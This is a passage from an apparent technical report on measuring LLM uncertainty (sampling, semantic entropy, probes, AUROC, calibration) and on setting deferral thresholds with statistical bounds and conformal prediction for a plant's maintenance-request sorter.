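When answers are free text, the software needs a way to decide whether two of them agree. Comparing their words takes little compute, but it counts "close the valve" and "shut the valve" as a disagreement. Most methods instead use a natural language inference model, a small model that classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so checking each pair in both directions takes 90 runs of this model. The software can then average the disagreement over all pairs or use a more elaborate summary such as kernel language entropy, which treats the answers as points in a network and measures how far the network breaks into separate clusters.

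Sampling works with any LLM but multiplies the computation needed. With ten samples per request, the sorter would produce 270 short labels for its 27 requests a day, which is a trivial amount. An assistant that writes a page of advice during an alarm would have to generate ten pages. Sending the ten prompts at once keeps the delay close to that of the slowest answer, though the plant still pays for all ten. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) rates the computation needed as medium for the sampling methods and low to medium for stated confidence.

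Ten samples also give a coarse score. If an LLM would choose the other label 5 percent of the time, all ten answers will still agree in about 60 percent of cases (0.95¹⁰). In those cases, the sorter would give a 5 percent doubt the same score of zero as a 0.1 percent doubt, whereas the token probability would distinguish them. If the LLM writes its label without reasoning first, the share of samples with that label is only a rough estimate of the label's probability, so a plant that can read the probability directly gains nothing by sampling. If the LLM does reason first, repeated answers can follow different lines of reasoning, and their disagreement provides information that the final label's probability doesn't.

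Another method, called self-detection, rewords the prompt five times and measures how much the answers differ. This tests whether a small change in wording changes the label, and it works even if a drug maker has made the LLM deterministic.

### Semantic entropy

Token probabilities mix differences in wording with differences in meaning, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, removes the differences in wording by sorting repeated answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. The score is then the entropy of the groups:

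SE = −Σ p_m ln p_m

where p_m is the share of answers in group m.

Suppose a fitter asks for the tightening torque of a flange bolt, and the software collects ten answers. Seven give 85 newton-metres in various wordings, two give 120 and one gives 58. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80 nats.

A nat is the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms. If all ten answers agreed, they would form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy would be 0 because ln 1 is 0. If all ten differed, the entropy would be ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. Zero entropy means that the model's answers are consistent, but the model can consistently give the wrong torque.

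The entropy depends on how the answers are grouped. Suppose the tenth answer had been "63 pound-feet", which is about 85 newton-metres. Correct grouping would give shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and an entropy of 0.50. A language inference model that doesn't convert units would leave groups of 7, 2 and 1, giving an entropy of 0.80. Merging answers that differ is a worse mistake, because treating "tighten to 85" and "tighten to 95" as equivalent would hide a real disagreement. For engineering quantities, ordinary code that extracts the number and converts the unit groups answers more reliably.

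The name also covers more than one calculation. The worked example counts answers, which needs only their text. Agnimo and colleagues weight each answer by its probability, which needs token probabilities. Kang and colleagues give a formula that averages −ln p_m over the groups without weighting each group by its share. For the torque example, this gives 1.42 instead of 0.80. A plant therefore can't take a cut-off value from one paper or toolkit and use it with another.

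Software can convert an entropy into a confidence between 0 and 1. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses a conversion that gives 1 at zero entropy and falls smoothly towards 0 as entropy rises. One such formula, e^(−SE), turns an entropy of 0.80 nats into a confidence of 0.45. The conversion preserves the ranking of answers by uncertainty, but it doesn't guarantee that answers with a confidence of 0.45 are right 45 percent of the time.

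### Classifiers trained on internal activity

Between reading the prompt and choosing a token, an LLM passes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, through a series of layers. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell showed in 2023 that a small classifier can use these numbers to estimate whether a statement is true. To build such a classifier, engineers run the LLM on several hundred or several thousand cases with known answers, save the hidden state h from one layer for each case, and mark each output right or wrong. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that

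F(h) = σ(w·h + b)

is close to 1 for right outputs and close to 0 for wrong ones. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Azaria and Mitchell's version uses a small neural network, but the principle is the same.

The finished classifier adds almost no delay, but collecting enough labelled cases to train it is difficult, especially cases where the LLM was wrong. Checking 500 urgent requests would give the plant only about 25 errors. A hidden state typically contains several thousand numbers, so the classifier could easily learn patterns that occur only by chance in those 25 cases. Engineers also have to test the classifier on cases they did not use for training, and retrain it whenever they change the LLM, because hidden states mean something different in each model.

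Semantic entropy probes reduce the labelling work. Engineers train the classifier to predict whether semantic entropy would be high, which requires repeated answers during training, but nobody has to mark those answers right or wrong. In use, the probe needs only a single run to estimate the semantic entropy of ten samples. Like semantic entropy, it misses mistakes that the model makes consistently.

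Other methods measure how far a hidden state lies from the hidden states of a set of training examples. In tests by Agnimo and colleagues, two such distance measures ranked among the five worst signals in 10 of 12 combinations of task and model. A distance measure can miss a hallucinated answer that looks typical, and it can flag a request that is unusual but easy. These measures still seem well suited to spotting unfamiliar requests, which the NIST framework encourages. A plant might therefore use one to notice that its requests have changed, but should not expect it to find wrong labels.

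### Measuring a signal's quality

Researchers usually measure discrimination with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1, and a random signal has an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the signal tends to give right answers higher uncertainty scores than wrong ones.

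Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. The software sorts answers into bins by confidence, for example from 0.9 to 1.0, and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total, and the last two terms are the bin's accuracy and its average confidence. The Brier score, which ISPE suggested for the draft medicines annex, is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. Lower is better for both.

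Suppose the sorter labels eight of ten requests correctly. Signal A gives each correct label a confidence of 0.99 and each wrong label 0.90. Signal B gives every label 0.80.

| Measure | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| ECE (bins 0.1 wide) | 0.17 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.162 | 0.160 |

Signal A is overconfident, but deferring everything below 0.95 would catch both errors. Signal B is perfectly calibrated but can't be used to identify either error. Their Brier scores are almost equal, with B's slightly better, so a plant that chose by Brier score alone would pick B, which is useless for deferral.

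The same thing happens with real signals. In one test in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy ranked answers moderately well (AUROC 0.70), but its confidence figures differed from actual accuracy by 66 percentage points on average (ECE 0.66).

Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. Kang and colleagues describe two standard methods. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into probabilities, and isotonic regression fits a rising step function. Both need labelled cases, and neither reverses the order of two answers, so neither can fix a signal that ranks errors as safe. The plant should therefore choose a signal by its discrimination, then recalibrate it if planners will see the number.

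AUROC summarises every possible threshold, including ones that would defer half the requests, but the relevant rate for the plant is one urgent request in ten. To catch 21 of the 25 misses within 50 deferrals, the signal can wrongly flag at most 29 of the 475 correct labels. If the scores of right and wrong labels follow two bell curves of equal width, catching that many requires an AUROC of about 0.96. With an AUROC of 0.86, the 50 deferred requests would include about 13 of the misses, and with 0.75 about 9. The bell curves are an assumption, so the plant should also count how many errors each signal catches at the deferral rate it can sustain.

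### How the signals compare

Kang and colleagues tested signals on Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, and GPT-4o-mini, available only through OpenAI's API. On general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, the trained methods did best. A classifier on Llama's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.80 for semantic entropy, 0.76 for stated confidence and 0.73 for P(True). LARS, a small trained model that needs only the question, the answer and the token probabilities, reached 0.86 with Llama and 0.85 with GPT-4o-mini. A company can therefore benefit from training a signal even without access to the LLM's hidden states, as long as the supplier provides token probabilities.

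No signal did well on every task. On school mathematics problems, stated confidence fell to 0.58 with Llama and 0.65 with GPT-4o-mini, while P(True) rose to 0.83 with GPT-4o-mini. On long biographies, every method scored between about 0.64 and 0.72, and stated confidence scored highest for both models.

Agnimo and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. They tested whether uncertainty signals rise when an LLM hallucinates, using Mistral-7B and two versions of Llama 2. In one task, RAGTruth, the models summarised supplied documents or answered questions from them, and human annotators marked any statement the documents did not support. The other tasks were short factual questions, long factual answers, and questions about things that do not exist, where the right response was to point that out. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the three models.

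| Signal | Answers from a given document | Short factual answers | Long factual answers | Things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| The same, length-normalised | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Average disagreement among ten answers | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
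| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Attention score (internal activity, no training) | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Number of tokens in the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Semantic entropy did worse than chance on the document task, which is the closest to an assistant that answers from plant manuals. One likely reason is that the method measures uncertainty about the question, whereas the annotators marked particular answers. These averaged 194 tokens, and sampling ten new answers may not reveal an unsupported sentence in a marked one. Long answers also rarely imply each other completely, so the method may put nearly every answer in its own group.

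Counting the tokens in an answer did as well on this task as the best signal in the table. Longer answers have more room for error. With the larger Llama model, 27 percent of the shortest fifth of answers contained a hallucination, compared with 85 percent of the longest fifth. Length normalisation removes the information about length, which may partly explain why it lowered the score from 0.64 to 0.44. Among answers of similar length, the token count was little better than chance, while the whole-answer probability still worked for Mistral but not for either Llama model. A plant that tests a signal on free text should compare it with answer length, because a signal that does no better is not worth adding.

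Agnimo and colleagues also checked whether the signals kept the same ranking from one test to another, using a measure that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement was 0.09 to 0.13 between different tasks with the same model, and 0.30 to 0.71 between different models on the same task. Knowing which signal works best on trivia questions therefore barely helps predict which will work best on maintenance requests. A plant that replaces its LLM for the same task has a somewhat better chance of keeping its signal.

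Signals that need more computation brought little benefit in this study. One such signal, which combines the whole-answer probability with the differences among ten samples, ranked answers much as the probability alone did. Sampling helped more in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation*, where kernel language entropy with ten samples beat both the highest token entropy and P(True) on 11 of 12 models. Its AUROC was 0.04 to 0.09 higher than that of token entropy. Whether that gain justifies generating ten answers instead of one depends on how much harm an extra missed error would do.

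*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey by Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), helps to explain why the methods often perform similarly. An LLM's hidden state determines its token probabilities, which determine the meanings of its answers. Each step discards some information, so a signal based only on meanings can't recover everything in the hidden state. To find out how much this matters, Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was right. The first used features of 20 sampled answers and their meanings, and the others added token probabilities, then hidden states, and finally the separate contributions of the model's components.

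The gains were small. On TriviaQA with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, AUROC rose from 0.87 with meanings alone to 0.88 with token probabilities and 0.91 with hidden states. On multiple-choice questions, which resemble the sorter's task because the answer is a single letter, it rose only from 0.80 to 0.81. Liang and colleagues also tested four established signals that use a formula or simple rule instead of a trained classifier. None did better than the classifier given the same kind of information, and in some cases they did much worse. These results suggest that labelled examples from the plant may be more useful than access to the model's internals. The classifiers' performance also fell as the LLM's confidence rose, so they may be less reliable at catching confident errors.

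Only some of the classifiers came near the AUROC of 0.96 that the sorter needs. The highest, 0.965, was on PopQA, a set of factual questions about famous and obscure subjects. An untrained signal with an AUROC like those in the table would leave most of the 25 misses in the routine queue, so the plant would have to defer many more requests or use a more accurate LLM.

The models in these studies are much weaker than current ones. Agnimo and colleagues' models got 86 to 93 percent of the short factual questions wrong, while the sorter might get 5 percent of urgent requests wrong. A stronger model's remaining errors could be easier or harder to detect, and the studies don't show which.

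### No good test on industrial text

These comparisons used encyclopedia articles, trivia, school mathematics, biographies and general documents, but no maintenance requests, alarm logs, operating procedures or other industrial text. DNV says that high-stakes fields still need their own test sets. Maintenance requests are short and full of local abbreviations and equipment numbers, and the same phrase can be harmless at one pump and urgent at another. The plant can use published results to draw up a shortlist, but it has to run its own test to choose from it, because the rankings carried over so little between Agnimo and colleagues' four tasks.

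It can run that test during the background trial that its acceptance criterion already requires. For each request, the software logs the probability of the label, ten sampled labels and the LLM's stated confidence, and a planner supplies the correct label. All the signals can then be compared on the same requests. Planners can also relabel old requests to collect more examples of errors, which are scarce.

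With few errors, the test can separate good signals from bad ones but can't detect small differences between good signals. If 25 of 500 urgent requests are mislabelled and a signal's measured AUROC is 0.85, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.95. A gain of 0.04 to 0.09, like the one from kernel language entropy, could easily be due to chance. Unless the difference is large, the plant should choose the signal that takes less computation.

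### Matching the signal to the deployment

A company that rents its LLM should first find out whether the interface returns token probabilities. If it does, the obvious starting point is the label's probability when the LLM sorts items into categories, and the probability of the whole answer when it writes free text. If it doesn't, the main option is to sample several answers to the same question and compare them. Agnimo and colleagues suggest signals based on contradictions among the samples, but found that these work poorly when the LLM answers from a supplied document. The LLM's stated confidence is worth adding because it takes little extra computation. BS Detector, for example, takes a weighted average of the agreement among the samples and the LLM's assessment of its own answer.

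Running an open-weight model on site lets the plant use every signal, including the attention score, which did well on the document task. The plant should still start with token probabilities, because a trained classifier is worth maintaining only if it beats them on new cases.

A strict time limit favours signals that come from the same run as the answer. If an operator needs advice within seconds and the supplier provides only text, the software may receive ten parallel answers in time but be unable to compare them before the deadline. The model's stated confidence may then be the only signal available. Unless tests on the plant's own alarms show that stated confidence can be used to detect errors, the system should treat the advice as having no uncertainty signal.

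| Deployment | Test first | Then consider | Extra cost in use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside supplier, text only | Agreement among ten answers for labels; semantic entropy for short free text | Adding stated confidence | About ten times the generation; up to 90 comparisons for free text | Coarse scores; consistent errors look safe |
| Outside supplier, token probabilities available | Probability of the label or of the whole answer | A small model trained on the text and token probabilities | Almost none | Less informative after long reasoning; the supplier may withdraw the probabilities |
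| Open-weight model on site | Token probabilities | A classifier on hidden states; the attention score for answers from documents | Almost none, but the classifier needs labelled errors | The classifier needs retraining when the model changes |
| Strict time limit | Token probabilities from the same run, using the lowest one for figures and settings | A classifier on hidden states, if the model runs on site | Almost none | With text only, little remains except stated confidence |

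## Turning a signal into a threshold

Once the plant has chosen an uncertainty signal, it has to decide what score is too high. It can use a calibration set, a batch of requests that planners have given the correct labels. "Calibration" here means setting the threshold, not checking stated confidence against accuracy. Suppose the plant collects 2,000 labelled requests, about ten weeks' worth, and the LLM gets 120 (6 percent) wrong.

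### Coverage and selective risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, treat a system that can decline to answer as a pair of functions. The first, f, produces a label for the input x. The second, g, equals 1 if the system uses the label and 0 if it defers. With an uncertainty score u(x) and a threshold t, g(x) is 1 whenever u(x) ≤ t. Then

coverage = E[g(x)]

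selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) × g(x)] / coverage

where y is the correct label, ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and E is the average over all the cases the system will meet. Nobody can observe that average, but a calibration set provides an estimate. If the system accepts m of n requests and k of the accepted labels are wrong, the estimated coverage is m/n and the estimated selective risk is k/m.

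To see how risk changes with coverage, the plant sorts its 2,000 requests from least to most uncertain and records the error rate so far after each one. The result is a risk–coverage curve that ends at 6 percent risk when coverage reaches 100 percent. As coverage shrinks, risk falls steeply if the signal is good but stays near 6 percent if the signal is useless.

| Threshold | Labels accepted | Coverage | Wrong labels accepted | Observed selective risk |
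|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 100% | 120 | 6.0% |
| Looser | 1,400 | 70% | 14 | 1.0% |
| Strict | 1,000 | 50% | 4 | 0.4% |

The strict threshold stops 116 of the 120 errors, but planners have to read half of all requests, 13 or 14 a day. Of the 1,000 labels deferred to them, 884 were right.

Even with a perfect signal, the system must defer some cases. If the LLM's error rate without deferral is μ and the target is α, it must defer at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of them (Kotte, 2026, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*). For the sorter and a 1 percent target, that is 0.05/0.99, or about 101 of the 2,000 requests. The strict threshold defers ten times as many, mostly because the signal ranks some right labels as more doubtful than wrong ones. A plant can calculate the minimum before it tests any signal, and if its planners couldn't handle even that many requests, it needs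 a more accurate LLM.

The plant's acceptance criterion allows the LLM to label at most 1 percent of accepted urgent requests as routine. Someone could easily apply this limit to all accepted labels by mistake.

### An upper bound on the error rate

Both thresholds seem to meet a 1 percent limit, since their observed error rates are 0.4 and 1.0 percent. But another 2,000 requests would give slightly different counts, so the plant needs an upper bound on the true rate. The usual choice is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, which extends the zero-error formula to tests with some errors. It is the error rate b at which k or fewer errors in m cases would happen with probability δ:

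Σ C(m, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(m−j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m. For a 95 percent bound, δ is 0.05. Software solves the equation with the inverse of the beta distribution, and a spreadsheet can do it too. For 4 errors in 1,000, the formula BETA.INV(0.95, 5, 996) returns 0.0091.

The strict threshold therefore has an upper bound of about 0.91 percent and passes. The looser one, with 14 errors in 1,400, has a bound of about 1.6 percent and fails. It could not have passed, because its observed error rate was already 1 percent and the bound is always above the observed rate.

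Some methods use Hoeffding's inequality instead, which is quicker to compute. It adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) to the observed rate, whatever that rate is. For the strict threshold, the upper bound is then 0.4 + 3.9 = 4.3 percent, so a plant with a 1 percent target would reject a threshold that meets the target under the exact calculation.

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) state the guarantee of such a bound precisely in *COIN*, a method for question answering. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the true error rate among accepted answers is no higher than the target. If the plant repeated the exercise with many fresh batches of requests, the calculated bound would fall below the true error rate in at most one batch in twenty. The plant has only one batch and can't tell whether it is one of these. The bound also doesn't apply to individual labels or to the number of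 errors in a particular month, which will vary by chance.

Like the zero-error formula, the guarantee assumes that the calibration requests and all future requests are independent draws from the same population. The plant should therefore calibrate on every request from a set period, since a selection of interesting ones would come from a different population. It must also keep the sorter's model, prompt, signal and threshold unchanged afterwards. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which applies the same bound to a system that checks mathematical answers, likewise certifies the complete pipeline in a frozen state.

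### Trying more than one threshold

The 5 percent chance of an unlucky result applies to one threshold, fixed before anyone looks at the labels. The plant tried two thresholds, and if each has a 5 percent chance of passing when it shouldn't, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 10 percent.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent equally among the thresholds. With two thresholds, each needs a 97.5 percent bound. For 4 errors in 1,000, that bound is about 1.02 percent. The strict threshold now fails because a second one was tested, even though the LLM and the requests are unchanged.

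The bound rises with the number of thresholds tested. Geifman and El-Yaniv limit the number of tests with a binary search, which tests a threshold in the middle of the range, moves up or down depending on the result, and repeats. A calibration set of 2,000 then needs only 11 tests, but dividing 5 percent by 11 would still raise the strict threshold's bound to about 1.27 percent.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes fixed sequence testing, which needs no correction for multiple testing. Before it sees the labels, the plant lists the thresholds in the order it will test them, from strictest to loosest. It tests each one at the full 95 percent level, stops at the first failure, and may then use any threshold that passed. In the example, the strict threshold passes at 0.91 percent and the looser one fails at 1.6 percent, so the plant uses the strict one.

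This procedure is valid because testing stops at the first failure. The plant can approve a threshold whose true error rate is above 1 percent only if the first such threshold in the list passes its test. The chance that it passes by luck is at most 5 percent, however long the list is.

However, the plant must fix the order in which it tests thresholds before it studies its risk–coverage curve. If it chooses to start with the strict threshold only after seeing the curve, it has the same 10 percent problem as before. The arithmetic in its report will look identical either way, so an assessor should ask for a dated test plan.

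The first threshold on a list can also be too strict. If it accepts only 200 requests, all labelled correctly, its upper bound is still about 1.5 percent because there are so few cases. It therefore fails a 1 percent target, and the plant has to stop before it reaches a threshold that would have passed. To meet that target, the first threshold must accept at least 299 requests, and well over that if a few errors are likely.

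Another way to avoid the correction is to choose the threshold on one batch of data and test it on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* describes both this option and the Bonferroni correction. Engineers can experiment as much as they like with the first batch, but splitting the data leaves fewer labelled cases for the test. If the plant split its 2,000 requests in half, the strict threshold would accept about 500 of the 1,000 test requests, with perhaps 2 errors. The bound would then be about 1.25 percent, and the plant would need more labels to pass.

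### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. Instead of one label, the system returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the standard version, which takes four steps:

1. For each of n calibration cases, calculate a score s, equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
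2. Choose the error rate α, and calculate (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at that position as the cut-off q.
4. For a new case, put every label with a probability of at least 1 − q into the set.

With 2,000 requests and α at 1 percent, the position is 2,001 × 0.99, rounded up to 1,981. If the 1,981st score is 0.97, the sorter includes every label with a probability of at least 0.03. A request with a 99 percent probability of being routine gets the set "routine", and the plant can act on it. A request with a 90 percent probability of being routine gets both labels, meaning "undecided", and goes to a planner.

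A new case's set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α, as long as the case comes from the same population as the calibration cases. This guarantee holds for any model and any signal, but a poor signal produces sets with both labels most of the time.

For a plant, this guarantee has two weaknesses. The first is that it covers all requests, including the undecided ones. A set with both labels always contains the correct one, so every error falls among the requests with a single label. If half of the requests get both labels and 1 percent of all sets are wrong, then 2 percent of the single labels are wrong. In general,

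selective risk = (share of all sets that are wrong) / coverage

as long as no set is empty. With only two labels, the method in fact reduces to a threshold on the label's probability. On the plant's 2,000 requests it would place that threshold where up to 19 wrong labels get through, which is looser than the threshold that failed with 14.

The other weakness is that the probability is an average over all the calibration sets the plant might have collected. Angelopoulos and Bates show that with 1,000 calibration cases and a 90 percent target, the true figure for any one calibration set is typically between 88 and 92 percent. Their formula implies that with 2,000 cases and a 1 percent error rate, the share of wrong prediction sets could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.5 percent, with a nearly even chance of exceeding 1 percent. An upper confidence bound limits that chance to 5 percent.

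| | Upper confidence bound | Conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Error rate among accepted outputs | Share of all cases whose set lacks the correct answer |
| How firmly | For at least 95% of calibration sets | On average over calibration sets |
| What it assumes | Future cases come from the same population | The same |
| What a deferral looks like | The score crosses the threshold | The set has more than one label |

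A plant with a limit on accepted errors should therefore use the confidence bound. Conformal sets suit an LLM that advises people better than one that sorts cases, because a person can choose from a short list. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) extends them to free-text answers, where the possible answers can't all be listed. The method first calculates how many answers the LLM must generate for at least one to be acceptable, then removes the most uncertain ones. With failures limited to 5 percent at each stage, the combined limit was 9.75 percent. On TriviaQA, the final set lacked an acceptable answer for 7.7 to 8.9 percent of questions, depending on the model. A fitter who asked for a tightening torque might therefore get three values, one of them probably right, and would still have to look up the correct one.

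### Results on question answering

Wang, Duan and colleagues tested COIN on general-knowledge and common-sense questions with five LLMs. It kept error rates within the chosen limits and retained more correct answers than an earlier method. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) compares the same Clopper–Pearson strategy with several alternatives. Lin and Dong used two small open-weight models on CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, and MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions. The target was at most 15 percent errors among accepted answers. They randomly split the questions into calibration and test sets 100 times and counted how often the error rate on the test set exceeded the target. The table averages their results over the two models.

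| How the threshold was set | CoQA: answers accepted | CoQA: splits over target | MedMCQA: answers accepted | MedMCQA: splits over target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the less uncertain half | 50% | 74% | 50% | 91% |
| Loosest threshold with at most 15% observed errors | 59% | 64% | 64% | 69% |
| Clopper–Pearson bound | 39% | 3% | 51% | 2% |
| Hoeffding bound | 33% | 1% | 45% | 0% |
| Lin and Dong's method | 46% | 13% | 59% | 8% |

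An engineer without statistical advice would probably use the method in the second row, which missed the target about two times in three. If a threshold's observed error rate is just under the limit, its true error rate has roughly an even chance of being over it. Picking the loosest such threshold also favours those whose error rates were low in the calibration data by chance. The Clopper–Pearson bound nearly eliminated the problem, but the system accepted 13 to 20 percentage points fewer answers.

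Lin and Dong's own method accepts more answers because its guarantee is weaker. It controls the error rate only on average, and only as the calibration set becomes very large. They acknowledge that it gives no assurance for any particular calibration set. That may be reasonable for a quiz application, but a plant will set one threshold and keep using it, so an average over thresholds it never used is of little help.

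Even a guarantee about the average error rate can fail. An earlier method called LEC accepts the loosest threshold that meets a slightly tightened condition on the average. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a case with 25 calibration examples in which this rule has a true error rate of 20.8 percent against a target of 20 percent. The excess is small, but the calculation is exact, so the claimed guarantee is false. The rule fails because loosening the threshold can raise or lower selective risk, depending on whether the newly accepted answers are wrong or right. A loose threshold can therefore look acceptable by chance after several stricter ones have failed. Fixed sequence testing avoids this by stopping at the first failure.

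None of these experiments came close to a 1 percent target. When Lin and Dong tightened their target to 5 percent, their method accepted only 12 percent of answers on CoQA and 10 percent on MedMCQA, and it found no usable threshold in about a fifth of the splits. Their models were weak, though. The published figures imply an error rate of 30 to 40 percent before any deferral. In Kotte's tests on other tasks, at targets of 20 percent or stricter, the best of three bounds certified a threshold in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, signal and target. The rest failed mostly because the models made too many errors to begin with.

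Geifman and El-Yaniv's image classifier is a closer comparison for the sorter. It mislabelled about 6.5 percent of small photographs, close to the sorter's 6 percent. Using roughly 5,000 calibration images, they guaranteed with 99.9 percent confidence an error rate below 1 percent on the images the model accepted, which were 78 percent of the total. A 1 percent target is therefore feasible for a model of this accuracy if the signal ranks errors well and the plant has enough labels, though maintenance requests may be harder to rank than photographs.

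### Separate limits for urgent and routine requests

The strict threshold looks acceptable so far, with 4 errors in 1,000 accepted requests and a properly obtained upper bound of 0.91 percent on the error rate. Now suppose that 60 of those requests were urgent, and that 3 of the 4 errors were urgent requests labelled routine.

| Correct label | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
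|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 60 | 3 | 5% | about 12% |
| Routine | 940 | 1 | 0.1% | about 0.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% | about 0.91% |

The LLM missed one in twenty accepted urgent requests, five times the plant's limit, and the true rate could be as high as one in eight. About 15 urgent requests a year would go into the routine queue unread. By the plant's earlier estimates, the LLM's misses alone would cause about one injury every 670 years, while the plant tolerates one every 1,000 years.

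The overall figure hides this because 94 percent of the accepted requests were routine, just as overall accuracy can hide a useless sorter. If only 4 urgent requests had been accepted and the LLM had missed all 4, the overall result would have been the same. Angelopoulos and Bates give a similar example for conformal prediction. If the prediction sets always contain the right answer for a group that makes up 90 percent of people, and never do for the other 10 percent, the system still achieves its target of 90 percent coverage.

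Checking the accepted "routine" labels as a group doesn't reveal the problem either. Only 3 of the 942 are wrong, or 0.3 percent. A planner can use that error rate to judge how far to trust a routine label, but it is low mainly because urgent requests are rare. To see the problem, the plant has to take the requests whose correct label is "urgent" and count how many the LLM missed.

The criterion should therefore set a separate error limit for each class. For the sorter, the first is the plant's existing limit on missed urgent requests. The second could allow up to 5 percent of accepted routine requests to be labelled urgent. The strict threshold easily meets the second limit but fails the first. The plant can test both limits at the full 95 percent confidence level without a correction, because Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when a system must pass every test, adding tests doesn't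 make a wrong approval more likely.

The threshold can also differ between the two labels. The LLM misses an urgent request only when it answers "routine", so the plant could keep a strict threshold for that answer and a looser one for "urgent". This would save planners some work, but it could also lower the miss rate without preventing any misses. If the looser threshold let through another 38 urgent requests, all labelled correctly, the miss rate would fall from 3 in 60 (5 percent) to 3 in 98 (about 3 percent), while the same three leaks waited in the queue. The plant should therefore report the number of missed urgent requests per year next to the percentage.

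Conformal prediction also has a version that calculates a separate cut-off for each class from that class's own scores. At the plant's usual rate, the calibration set would contain about 100 urgent requests. For a 1 percent error rate, the cut-off is the score at position 101 × 0.99, rounded up to 100, which is the highest score. The sorter would return "routine" alone only if "urgent" had a lower probability than it had for any of the 100 urgent calibration requests. With fewer than 99 urgent requests, the method could never rule out "urgent". Even with enough requests, the 1 percent is an average. The upper confidence bound on the miss rate for 100 urgent requests without a miss is about 3 percent.

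The number of urgent requests limits what the plant can prove, whichever method it uses. The next table shows how many accepted urgent requests the plant needs for a 95 percent upper bound of 1 percent. The last column assumes that the LLM accepts 60 percent of the 500 urgent requests that arrive each year.

| Urgent requests labelled routine | Accepted urgent requests needed | Time to collect them |
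|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 12 months |
| 1 | 473 | 19 months |
| 2 | 628 | 25 months |
| 3 | 773 | 31 months |

The plant has to choose a row before the test begins. If it plans for 299 requests, finds one miss and continues to 473, it has given itself a second chance to pass, and the same correction applies as for a second threshold. The shortest test is also the hardest to pass. A system with a true miss rate of 0.5 percent, half the allowed rate, would get through 299 urgent requests without a miss only about 22 percent of the time. It would pass the 773-request test, which allows up to three misses, about 46 percent of the time. To have a good chance of passing the shortest test, a system needs a true miss rate nearer 0.1 percent.

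The plant can shorten the wait by adding urgent requests from several years of old records to the test, as long as people still write them in much the same way. This works because the miss rate on urgent requests, unlike the overall error rate, doesn't depend on the mix of urgent and routine ones. The plant should not use only the requests that planners marked urgent at the time, because the LLM may miss the same kinds of urgent request that planners missed, such as a leak that the operator described as "a bit of weeping". The only way to find those is to have someone reread a sample of the old requests marked routine.

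## Errors that uncertainty signals do not reveal

A threshold stops only the errors that the LLM is uncertain about. At the chemical plant, four wrong labels passed the strict threshold because the LLM was confident about them, and three of the four were for urgent requests. A random sample will contain very few confident errors, so it is better to look for them by cause. The LLM may lack a fact or have learned something false, the requests may have changed since calibration, or someone may have written the text to mislead the LLM. In systems that act over many steps, small risks at each step also add up.

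### Missing information

An operator types "set machine speed to 100 RPM" into a chat window connected to a machine's controller. The machine has a light curtain, a set of light beams that detects anyone reaching in. The safety rules allow the command if the curtain is clear, but they require a speed of zero if something is blocking the beams, in which case the system must refuse. The right response to this command therefore depends only on the machine's state.

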